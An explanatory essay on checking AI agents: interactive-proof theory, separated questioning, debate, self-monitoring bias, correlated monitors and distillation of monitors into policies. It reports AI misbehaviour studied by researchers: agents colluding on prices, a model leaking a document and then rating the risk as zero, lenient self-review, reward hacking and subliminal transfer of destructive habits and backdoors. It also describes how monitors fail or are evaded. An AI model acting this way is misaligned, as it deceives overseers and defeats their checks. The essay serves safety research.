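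Two theorems describe what a verifier can check in this way. The first, IP = PSPACE, covers a single prover. The verifier can then check exactly those claims that a computer could settle in unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length. An example is the claim that the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves.

With two or more provers who can't communicate, MIP = NEXP, so the verifier can check claims whose shortest proofs may be exponentially long, too long for it to read. Complexity theorists believe that NEXP contains much harder problems than PSPACE. Barak and colleagues explain that the verifier's effort grows roughly with a power of the logarithm of the computation's length, plus the time it takes to read the question. For a computation of $2^{100}$ steps, the logarithm is only 100. Doherty, Liang and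 colleagues (2008), in *The quantum moment problem and bounds on entangled multi-prover games*, credit MIP = NEXP to Babai, Fortnow and Lund and to Feige and Lovász, and note that two provers and a single round of questions are enough.

The second prover helps because it doesn't know what the first was asked. A single prover hears every question, so it can make each new answer consistent with its earlier ones.

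### The clause game

A small game makes the effect of separation exact. A clause is a statement such as "$a$ is true, or $b$ is true, or $c$ is false", which fails only if all three parts fail. Two provers claim to know values for the variables that satisfy every clause on a very long list. The verifier doesn't have time to read all the values, so it plays rounds like this:

1. It picks a clause at random and asks the first prover for the values of its three variables.
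2. It picks one of those variables at random and asks the second prover for its value, without revealing the clause.
3. It accepts if the first prover's values satisfy the clause and both provers gave the same value for the variable they had in common.

Provers who are telling the truth can both read from the same list of values and pass every time. Now suppose they are lying, and no choice of values satisfies more than 7/8 of the clauses.

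The second prover sees only the name of a variable, so any plan it follows amounts to a fixed value for each one. Those values fail at least 1/8 of the clauses. When the verifier happens to pick a failing clause, the first prover must change at least one of the three values to satisfy it, and the verifier has at least a 1/3 chance of asking the second prover about a changed variable. The provers therefore pass a round with probability at most

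$$1 - \tfrac{1}{8}\times\tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{23}{24}.$$

The chance of passing one round is at most $23/24$, or about 96%, so passing a single round is weak evidence. But the chance of passing 100 successive rounds is at most $(23/24)^{100}$, or about 1.4%.

The provers can reach this limit but can't beat it. With three variables and the eight clauses that cover every combination of "true" and "false", any choice of values fails exactly one clause. If the provers agree to call all three variables true, the only clause that fails is "$a$ is false, or $b$ is false, or $c$ is false". When the first prover gets that clause, it says that $a$ is false, and the provers fail only if the verifier asks the second prover about $a$. They pass 23 rounds in 24 on average. Tossing coins together beforehand doesn't help, because a random plan is a mixture of fixed plans and none of them does better.

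One prover who sees both questions can always pass. It picks values that satisfy the clause it is asked about, which is always possible for a single clause, and repeats the relevant value in answer to the second question. It can do this in every round, even if its values for one clause contradict its values for another. The game then gives the verifier no information, because false claims pass as often as true ones. The same is true of two provers if the second one learns which clause the verifier picked.

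The verifier also has to finish each round before starting the next. If it sent all 100 questions at once, a prover could base each answer on all of them, so multiplying the probabilities would no longer be justified.

A false claim might leave only one clause in a million unsatisfied, in which case the game would hardly ever expose it. According to Barak and colleagues, work on two-prover systems led to a solution, the PCP theorem. It shows how to rewrite any efficiently checkable proof so that a verifier who reads only a few random bits still has a good chance of noticing if the claim is false.

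### A promise that one agent could break

Two separated provers can also commit to an answer without revealing it, using a method that Barak and colleagues describe. The answer is a bit $b$, either 0 or 1. Beforehand, the provers secretly agree on a random bit $d$ and a random string $w$ of $n$ bits. The symbol $\oplus$ means bitwise exclusive-or.

The verifier sends a random string $r$ to the first prover only. That prover replies with $w$ if $d$ is 0 and with $w \oplus r$ if $d$ is 1. The second prover sends $b \oplus d$. The replies look completely random to the verifier, so they reveal nothing about $b$. Later, the second prover reveals $b$ and $w$, and the verifier checks them against the earlier replies.

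To switch to the opposite answer, the second prover would need to present $w \oplus r$ instead of $w$. It has never seen $r$, so it would have to guess, and with $n = 20$ it would succeed about once in a million attempts. If a single agent played both parts, it would know $r$ and could reveal either answer. A single prover can also make binding promises, but only by assuming that certain problems are hard to compute.

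### What counts as communicating

These results require only that the provers not communicate once the questioning starts. Before then, they can meet, agree on a strategy for every possible question and share a list of random numbers, so they need not be independent.

Two runs of one network can meet this condition. Their shared weights and instructions count as a strategy agreed in advance, which the theorem allows, so the runs don't need separate weights or training. Their contexts must stay separate, with no shared memory, file or message board. Software could run the same agent twice in a row, as long as it erased the first conversation before starting the second.

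Because a language model's output is partly random, two honest runs might give different values for the same variable and fail the test. A developer can prevent this by giving both runs the same written solution before the questioning starts.

The verifier itself can carry information between provers that are meant to be separate. Crépeau and Yang (2018), in *Verifier Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs*, illustrate this with a deliberately ridiculous protocol. The verifier tells the first prover a secret string, passes its reply to the second prover, and asks the second prover for the secret. The first prover can put the secret in its reply, so the second can learn it even though the provers can't communicate directly. Crépeau and Yang don't claim that any published protocol is unsound, only that the proofs had overlooked this risk.

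A lead agent that questions a coder and a tester could easily make the same mistake. If it summarises the coder's answer and asks the tester to comment, the tester then knows what to agree with. The clause game avoids this problem because the verifier can choose both questions before it hears any answer.

Closing the obvious channels may not stop agents from coordinating. Anthropic had three to eight agents act as competing sellers. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Agents under questioning could similarly use a shared log or work folder to match their answers.

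Provers who share entangled quantum particles are the one exception, because they can coordinate better than the classical limit without sending any message. Doherty and colleagues note that entanglement raises the best chance of winning a standard two-player game from 75% to about 85%. Agents that run on ordinary computers don't have this option.

### Cross-examining a copy

AI researchers have applied the two-prover idea to debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person with less expertise judges. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI tested debates about physics questions with people in all the roles. Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with smart judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could often avoid being caught by using an ambiguous phrase and deciding later what it meant.

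For example, a dishonest debater might say that there are five primes between 0 and 10, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The true number is four. If the opponent attacks the second count, the debater can reply that the two primes are 5 and 7. If the opponent attacks the addition, the debater can say that the ranges don't overlap. Both defences are plausible, but they depend on different meanings of "between".

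The researchers' remedy was cross-examination, in which the honest debater may question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has happened since. Here the honest debater would ask whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says yes, the honest debater attacks the addition, because 5 is counted twice. If the copy says no, the honest debater attacks the second count. If the opponent later gives a different answer, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

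Like the second prover in the clause game, the copy has to answer without knowing which answer will be convenient. In theory, the gain is also the same. Debate alone lets a judge with limited time settle the problems in PSPACE, and cross-examination extends this to NEXP.

The debaters in the OpenAI team's trials were people, who can't be copied as easily as software can, so the team had to imitate copying, for instance by going back to an earlier point in the debate when a debater's answer came as a surprise. This relied on the debaters' good faith, so the trials are only weak evidence about how trained models would behave. The researchers also worried that training might be unstable, because a debater would benefit from answers that its own copies can predict but its opponent can't, and such a game may have no settled best strategy.

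A more basic difficulty is that real debaters have limited ability. A dishonest debater might present an argument so long and tangled that nobody, including the debater itself, can find the mistake. Its copies could then answer every question consistently, and the honest debater would know that the conclusion was wrong but not which step to attack.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) adapts the theory of interactive proofs to trained models by limiting the prover and the verifier to specified sets of strategies. It also adapts zero-knowledge proofs, from which the verifier learns only that the claim is true. The theorems assume that the verifier follows its procedure exactly, but a trained verifier can make mistakes, so a developer would have to test how often provers can fool it.

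Questioning agents separately is also weaker when their claim lacks the structure of the clause game. Liars in that game can agree on any story, but every story breaks at least one clause in eight, and the verifier can recognise a broken clause. An ordinary false claim may contain no error that the questioner can recognise. Suppose a developer asks two copies of a coding agent, in sealed contexts, whether a program contains a back door. If the network has learned to describe the back door as a debugging tool, both copies can give the same innocent account. Their agreement would show only that the story is consistent. To find out whether it's true, the developer needs to ask questions whose answers can be checked against other evidence, such as what the program does when it runs.

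## Can a model monitor itself as well as a separate monitor can?

A monitor is only useful if it catches the errors that its policy actually makes. Suppose a policy takes a harmful action in 1% of cases. If an independent monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, 0.1% of cases get through. If the monitor shares the policy's blind spots and misses 80%, then 0.8% get through, and the check has prevented only a fifth of the harm. In symbols,

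$$P(\text{harm gets through}) = P(\text{policy errs}) \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{policy errs}).$$

A developer has to measure how often the monitor misses the policy's own errors, because a monitor might miss 10% of the errors in a standard test set but 80% of those made by a policy with the same weights. AI control, the study of how to use AI models safely even if they can't be trusted, relies on such checks.

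As with repeated votes, running the same monitor again doesn't help if it keeps making the same mistakes. If ten independent checks each missed 80% of errors, only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of errors would get past all ten. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models the cases between independent and identical checks by giving each error its own probability $\alpha$ of passing a check, so that it passes $k$ checks with probability $\alpha^k$. Extra checks rarely catch errors with $\alpha$ close to 1, which are the ones the policy tends to make and the monitor tends to accept.

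A model that monitors itself can fail in two ways. It may be lenient because the action appears in its context as its own work, and a fresh context could fix this. It may also misjudge the action even in a fresh context, because the weights that produced the mistake also produce the judgment. Fixing that would take different weights or better evidence.

### The same action in a different part of the context

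In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models for leniency by changing only where the action being rated appeared. A chat model's context consists of turns from the user and turns from the model. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user turn in a fresh context. In the other formats, the model either rated an action it had written in its previous turn or wrote and rated the action in the same turn.

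In the code review test, models wrote patches for real software issues and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. Software tests then showed which patches worked. The AUROC here is the share of pairs of one working and one broken patch in which the working patch got the higher rating, with ties counting as half. For example, if two working patches are rated 9 and 6 and two broken ones are rated 7 and 2, the working patch has the higher rating in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

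The model's AUROC for distinguishing working patches from broken ones was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. Given one working and one broken patch, it therefore ranked them wrongly about 1%, 8% and 11% of the time, respectively. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so raising them all equally would not have changed it. It fell because the ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones.

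These AUROC figures come only from the test of code correctness, but the bias also appeared in other tests. In one, hidden instructions in the code had led the model to write an insecure patch. In one version of that test, the model was five times more likely to approve the patch when it appeared as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but as 0 after leaking it itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

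Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written the patch, or that another model had, typically changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Letting the model reason for longer didn't consistently reduce the bias.

The bias was strongest when models judged actions they had themselves produced. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the two formats that presented them as its own, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a self-monitor on a fixed set of examples could therefore overestimate how well it will work in use. Khullar and colleagues also point out that a monitor can be lenient towards itself without intending to deceive, so evidence that a model isn't scheming doesn't show that it can monitor itself.

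In this test, a monitor with the same weights but a fresh context was nearly perfect, so a different network could hardly have done better. But the tasks were short, and the researchers had few examples of models spontaneously taking seriously harmful actions. It's unclear how large the bias would be after hours of work on one task.

### Errors that a model could correct but doesn't

Leniency could also stop a model from fixing its own mistakes. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted identical errors either into a user's message or into the model's own reply, and recorded how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The self-correction blind spot is

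$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in a user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop in its recovery rate. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Some of the errors were trivial, such as giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1.

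This blind spot can also be reduced without a separate context. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, and training one model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced it by 76.0%. Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot. Tsui found that ordinary training data contained very few examples of writers noticing and correcting their mistakes, which would explain why the other models rarely did so.

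The 64.5% figure also doesn't estimate how many real mistakes a fresh context would catch, because the researcher chose the errors. When models saw real mistakes they had made and left uncorrected, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch many of the others.

Current coding agents still have trouble noticing problems in their own work. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao et al., 2026) tested 11 models on 212 real programming tasks. The original human solution to each task had introduced a defect that developers fixed later, typically after about three months. On average, the agents completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% without the defect. The best, Claude Opus 5, managed 24.5%. When told what the defect was, models succeeded 91.2% of the time on average.

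The agents could therefore usually fix these defects but rarely foresaw them. Widely used code-review instructions didn't improve the result. A prompt to look for future problems raised Opus 5's score by 11.3 points, though such prompts often made agents worse at the original task. Patel and colleagues didn't test whether a separate monitor would do better. It might not, since human reviewers had also missed the original defects.

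### What a fresh context gains and loses

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to test fresh-context review, in which the reviewer can't see the original conversation. The 30 test items were code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Precision is the percentage of the reviewer's findings that matched a planted error, recall is the percentage of planted errors the reviewer found, and F1 combines the two.

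| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context, finished work only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Fresh context, with the original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same context, first review | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Same context, second review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

A review in a fresh context clearly beat a second review in the same context, but its 1.5-point lead over a single self-review could easily be due to chance. The paper's first version claimed that this lead was real. Song withdrew the claim after finding that, in one self-review run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. Without that run, the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison with the second review is also confounded, because the fresh reviews were in English and the others were in Korean, the language of the reviewed material.

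These results suggest a much smaller benefit than Khullar and colleagues found. The difference may come from the tasks, since a model could be less lenient when listing faults than when rating a whole patch.

A fresh context also withholds information that the reviewer may need. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted nine defects in each of 47 software design documents and wrote a conversation to go with each, in which a developer and a model agreed on the design. One reviewer saw only the document. Another, running on the same model, also saw the conversation, presented as its own earlier exchange. These are the percentages of defects they found:

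| Defect | Document only | With the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed decision is missing from the document | 62.4 | 94.8 |
| The document conflicts with a requirement stated only in the conversation | 0.2 | 98.3 |
| The fault is visible in the document | 88.4 | 87.5 |

The middle row is deliberately extreme, because Farrag kept only conflicts that reviewers couldn't detect from the document alone. If the developer asked for commands to expire after 60 seconds and the design specifies five minutes, a reviewer who never saw the request can't tell that anything is wrong.

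Seeing the conversation made almost no difference to how the reviewer treated faults that were visible in the document. This is consistent with the evidence of leniency, because Khullar and colleagues found that bias was strongest towards a model's own output, and the reviewer hadn't really written the design.

A developer can reduce the loss by giving the reviewer the agreed requirements without the rest of the conversation. Farrag suggests a short record of decisions, though the experiment didn't include one. In the example of a coder misled by a web page, a reviewer with the user's requirements could check the code against them without reading the page.

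### What different weights gain

A fresh context can't correct a mistake that the network makes every time. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had three other models review the same 30 pieces of work in fresh contexts. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%.

GPT-5.4's ability, rather than its difference from Claude, may explain the extra errors found. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. A weaker outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an F1 of 24.0, below Claude's 28.6, so a different model isn't always a better monitor.

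Which errors each review found is more informative about the effect of the weights. Of the errors found by either of two fresh Claude reviews, both found 52% on average. The overlap between Claude and another model was 37 to 46%. Claude's reviews in fresh and original contexts overlapped by 60%, so there was no clear sign that changing the context changed which errors it found. The lower overlap between models is only suggestive evidence that different weights change what a reviewer notices, because overlap also depends on how many errors each reviewer finds.

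The study has other limits. One author planted the errors and analysed the results, and excluded 14 failed reviews as well as the questionable run. The headline figures come from the first run, in which Claude found 56 errors, compared with 37 and 29 in later runs. Across the runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs between 30.0% and 42.7%. The software that matched findings to planted errors could credit a reviewer for naming the right line even if the reviewer described the wrong problem.

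*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of shared weights more directly. Six small models answered questions about medical images. Each then judged wrong answers from all six models, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them. A statistical model adjusted for how lenient each judge was overall and how convincing each wrong answer was.

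All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than another model's, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a model would accept another model's wrong answer half the time, it would accept its own about 70% of the time at an odds ratio of 2.32 and about 90% of the time at 8.53. When checking their own work, the models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers on average, not far from the 80% in the example at the start.

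Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much. The new answer repeated the original error, or was compatible with it, 79.0% of the time. After five rounds of using the model's verdicts as feedback, most wrong answers remained uncorrected and the model accepted them. These models are small and the images are hard to interpret, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger models or other tasks.

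*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku and general knowledge. It measured verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers. If the verifier also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If it accepts 80% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 3 points.

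Verifiers from a different model family gave the largest gains, and models checking themselves gave the smallest. Among verifiers from other families, those whose solutions resembled the solver's were more likely to accept its wrong answers. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that AI judges favour similar models. Reasoning training made models better at checking other families' answers but worse at checking their own. Lu and colleagues think this is because reasoning models already check their work as they solve a problem. They found signs of such checks in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's. If the same model then checked its answer again, most of the remaining errors would be ones it had already missed.

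Not every model favours its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that eight models, as a group, ranked their own medical conversations higher than outside judges did. But one model, Opus, scored its own conversations more harshly than the outside judges did. A developer therefore has to test the particular policy and monitor together.

### Better evidence for the same monitor

Part of what different weights provide can also come from a better-designed check. Jin and colleagues built one that uses the same network throughout but gives each step a fresh context:

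1. One run answers the question without seeing the proposed answer. If the two answers differ, the model turns the difference into a neutral question about the image.
2. Another run answers that question from the image alone, without seeing either answer.
3. The model decides which answer the observation supports, with the answers in random order.

The proposed answer passes only if the observation supports it. This check accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than the best alternative that also hid the proposed answer. An earlier version caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

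Separate access can help even more by giving the monitor facts that don't depend on any model's judgment. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), six reviewers judged whether coding agents' patches solved the intended problem. When given unchecked structured evidence, they caught more bad patches but also rejected more good ones. When given results from the official tests, five of the six improved on both measures, and two correctly judged all 122 patches in the final evaluation. Larger reviewers weren't consistently better.

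Guo and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because official tests nearly give the reviewer the answer. On new work, somebody has to write the tests, and a model that misunderstood the task might repeat the misunderstanding in them.

### Acting alike without communicating

Preventing two agents from communicating doesn't guarantee that they act independently. Anthropic's competing sellers still matched prices through public listings. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each was trying to maximise its own profit.

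Economists call this situation Bertrand competition. Suppose three sellers pay 10 for an item, charge 16, share 30 customers equally and each earn 60. If customers always choose the cheapest seller, one that drops its price to 15.99 gets all 30 customers and earns almost 180, until the others respond. Repeated undercutting would push the price towards 10. In the version with a private channel, one agent said in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". Agents running on the same model could each reach that conclusion without discussing it, then use the public listings to keep their prices aligned.

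Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, since sellers competing fiercely would also charge the same price, close to wholesale. Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion but doesn't report how far above wholesale the agents' prices settled. In another of its experiments, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. The agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

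A policy and a monitor with the same weights could reach the same wrong judgment without communicating. A developer can't remove everything they share, because the monitor has to see the action it is judging. To find out how often they fail together, the developer has to test the monitor on the policy's real errors, and test it again if later training merges the monitor into the policy.

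## Does merging agents by distillation destroy safety properties?

Merging a monitor into the policy it checks saves the developer the cost of running the monitor. Suppose a coder writes programs and a monitor blocks the unsafe ones. The developer then trains a student model on the approved programs. If the training goes well, the student will rarely write anything the monitor would have blocked, so on requests like those in training it may be as safe as the coder and monitor together.

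The argument against this is that distillation copies the monitor's verdicts on the training examples, but doesn't keep a second model checking every program. When a new kind of request arrives, the team still runs the monitor on the result, while the student has only what it learned from the old examples and no other model checks its work.

### What approved examples leave out

Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the coder writes program $y$ for request $x$, and let $m(x,y)$ be 1 if the monitor approves the program and 0 if it blocks it. If the coder tries again after each rejection, the team releases $y$ with probability

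$$\pi_{\text{team}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,m(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)\,m(x,y')}.$$

The student learns to match this distribution on the training requests. If the monitor approved everything the coder wrote for those requests, the training data are the same as they would have been without a monitor. A monitor that blocks any program that deletes backups therefore affects the data only if the coder wrote such a program.

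A developer can teach the student more of the monitor's judgment by including rejected programs, and the reasons for rejecting them, in the training data. The student might then learn to write a verdict after each program. But it would be judging its own program in the same context where it wrote it, and Khullar and colleagues found that models are lenient towards their own work in that setting.

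### What the developer gives up

The most important loss is that the coder and the monitor can no longer fail separately. Suppose an unfamiliar kind of request leads the coder to write an unsafe program half the time, and the monitor misses 10% of those programs. The team then releases an unsafe program for 5% of these requests. A student that inherited the coder's weakness but never learned how the monitor would respond could release one for 50% of them. The actual difference depends on how well the student generalises and whether the monitor shared the coder's blind spot.

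Limits on access are also hard to preserve. Suppose the monitor can open a confidential list of customers and the coder can't. If the developer trains the student on the monitor's comments, parts of the list may end up in the weights, where file permissions can't restrict access to them. If the developer keeps the list out of the training data instead, the student has to check programs without it.

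A team's log can show that the monitor rejected the third version of a program, why it did so, and that a person overruled it. After an accident, an investigator can use the log to tell whether the monitor missed the danger or somebody ignored its warning. The student's log might also contain an objection, but the same model wrote both the objection and the program. Distilling a team, like distilling an ensemble, leaves one output in place of several that could have disagreed.

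Finally, when the monitor and coder are separate, a developer can replace a lenient monitor without changing the coder. In a merged model, training for stricter checking also changes the weights used to write code, so the developer has to test both checking and coding again.

The design of a merged model implies that it loses the access limits, the records and the ability to replace agents separately. Experiments are needed to measure how much safety is lost when the parts can't fail separately.

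### Merging the workers or the checker

None of this is an argument against merging agents that do the work, as long as the monitor stays outside.

| What the developer merges | What still checks the work | What the developer may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher, coder and technical writer into one worker | The same monitor | Messages that the monitor could read, and mistakes the workers caught in one another's work |
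| Several monitors into one | One monitor, separate from the worker | Disagreement among the monitors |
| Monitor into the worker | Nothing outside the worker | Separate failure, access limits, the record of objections and separate replacement |

Some teams don't have separate workers and checkers. In a debate, every agent proposes answers and criticises the others, so distilling a debate merges both roles.

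### Habits that pass through a filter

Approved examples can carry a trait that the monitor was supposed to stop. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their method. For example, the researchers prompt the teacher to be obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They then train a student on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes starts to name cats as its favourite animal.

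Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0 + \Delta$ the teacher's weights, where $\Delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply it by $\Delta$:

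$$\Delta^\top (\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The result is never negative, so a small step can't move the student away from the teacher's trait, whatever the input is about. If the student had started from different weights, one of the $J$s would be a different matrix, and the result could be positive or negative.

Later experiments found that sharing a base model helps a lot but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave small language models a preference for an animal, then trained student models on numbers those models wrote. Control students learned from numbers written by a model without the preference. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control did, and the typical increase among those students.

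| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason for the difference. The student learns a direction in its internal activity that has roughly the same effect as the teacher's prompt, and part of that direction is specific to the model. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, but *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) also concludes that the effect is strongest when the models share a base model, and that there is decent evidence of transfer between different base models.

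Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, found the same effect with a dangerous habit instead of a harmless animal preference. They trained a teacher agent on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response, until it deleted things too readily. The teacher then carried out 400 safe tasks, such as listing directories and writing reports. A filter discarded every record that contained words like "delete", "purge" or "wipe", or that named a destructive tool, and the student trained on the rest.

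When a task could be handled either destructively or harmlessly, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the same model without this training. The student's rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs. In a simulation where the agent could investigate before acting, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of its attempts, compared with 6.4% for the model without this training. Having a language model audit the examples didn't prevent the transfer either.

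This is the closest experimental parallel to training on approved outputs. The filter acted as a crude monitor, and the student still learned a habit even though the filter would have removed every visible instance of it. Dang and colleagues point out that an auditor who reads one example at a time can miss a pattern in the whole collection, including one that the filter created by discarding so many records. The filter kept only 64 to 245 of the teacher's 400 records, depending on the run.

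Other traits can spread this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students can pick up capabilities and backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to give harmful answers, then used them to train students on harmless prompts. Misalignment spread even when the student wrote all the training text and the teacher only scored its words. This method transferred more misalignment than training on the teacher's text.

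When a team is merged, the student may inherit the coder's bad habits without the monitor that kept them in check. Many teams meet the condition that makes transfer strongest, because their agents run on one model and the developer trains another copy of it as the student. But the researchers in these experiments deliberately gave their teachers strong traits, and none of the teachers belonged to a team with a monitor. The results therefore don't show that distilling a well-behaved team makes it unsafe, and a cautious teacher might even pass on its caution.

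### Judges that share a weakness

A reward model is a checker that scores a policy's answers by how much people would probably like them, and training pushes the policy towards high scores. The policy can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models should make this harder, since an answer that one member overrates may still get a low score from the others.

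Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?*, using models older and much smaller than today's. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary examples. But when one of them selected its highest-scoring answer from many candidates, reward models from the same pretraining run also overrated that answer, while those from other runs rated it much lower.

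Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs therefore worked better. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, a larger model rated the answers chosen by a single reward model above the original policy's answers 85.3% of the time on average. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run and 90% for one whose members didn't.

But separate pretraining did not stop reward hacking. Policies trained against the more diverse ensembles still learned to format about half of their helpful answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. Their summaries doubled in length. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, and every reward model exaggerated that preference. The reward models had all learned from the same ratings, so different starting weights couldn't correct what they learned from those ratings.

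Using more varied models doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained on school mathematics with four judges from four model families. Its accuracy improved at first, then fell while the judges' scores kept rising. One of the judges was the policy itself, so the panel wasn't fully independent.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose judge $j$ gives an answer the score

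$$r_j = q + e_j,$$

where $q$ is its true quality and $e_j$ is the judge's error. If three judges all score an answer 8, its quality may be 8 and their errors zero, or its quality may be 5 and each error 3. Both cases produce the same scores and no disagreement. To tell them apart, a developer needs outside evidence, such as a test that doesn't depend on the judges.

A policy that can try many answers makes a shared error more dangerous, because it may find the answers that the judges overrate most. If the policy tries $K$ answers and the judges' average error has variance $v$ (and no unusually heavy tails), the expected amount by which they overrate the winner is at most

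$$\sqrt{2v \log K},$$

apart from any error that affects every answer equally. With five judges whose individual errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation 0.5, this limit is about $2.0\sigma$ for 32 answers and $2.9\sigma$ for 1,000. If the judges' errors were independent, it would be about $1.2\sigma$ for 32 answers.

Ensembles are still useful. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that improvements carry over to the true goal when the ensemble's average score is close enough to that goal. In a test by Afrin and Shihab, using five judges instead of one to choose answers raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, although the model that wrote the answers was very weak.

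These results apply most directly to distillation that uses a checker's scores as a reward. AgentArk's best method does this, with a grader that starts from the student's own weights. Training the student to copy approved answers is less likely to exploit the checker's mistakes, because the student isn't rewarded for finding answers that fool it. The policy and the judges remained separate models in nearly all of these experiments, so they didn't measure how much worse a merger would be. But they do show that a monitor with separate weights may protect a team less than its developer expects, in which case merging it would also lose less protection.

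### What AgentArk's robustness test measured

AgentArk is the most detailed example in this area of distilling a team into one model. Luo and colleagues, who developed it, report that distillation made the student more robust. They tested the student on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people and models to repeat common misconceptions. They scored its answers with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. After process-aware distillation, the student's BLEU score rose from 0.603 to 0.663, and its ROUGE-1 score, which counts single words, from 0.614 to 0.666.

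Shared wording is a poor measure of truth. If the reference answer is "You cannot see the Great Wall from the Moon", the false answer "You can see the Great Wall from the Moon" shares eight of its nine words, while the correct answer "No, it is far too narrow" shares none. The higher scores could come from more truthful answers or from a change in style.

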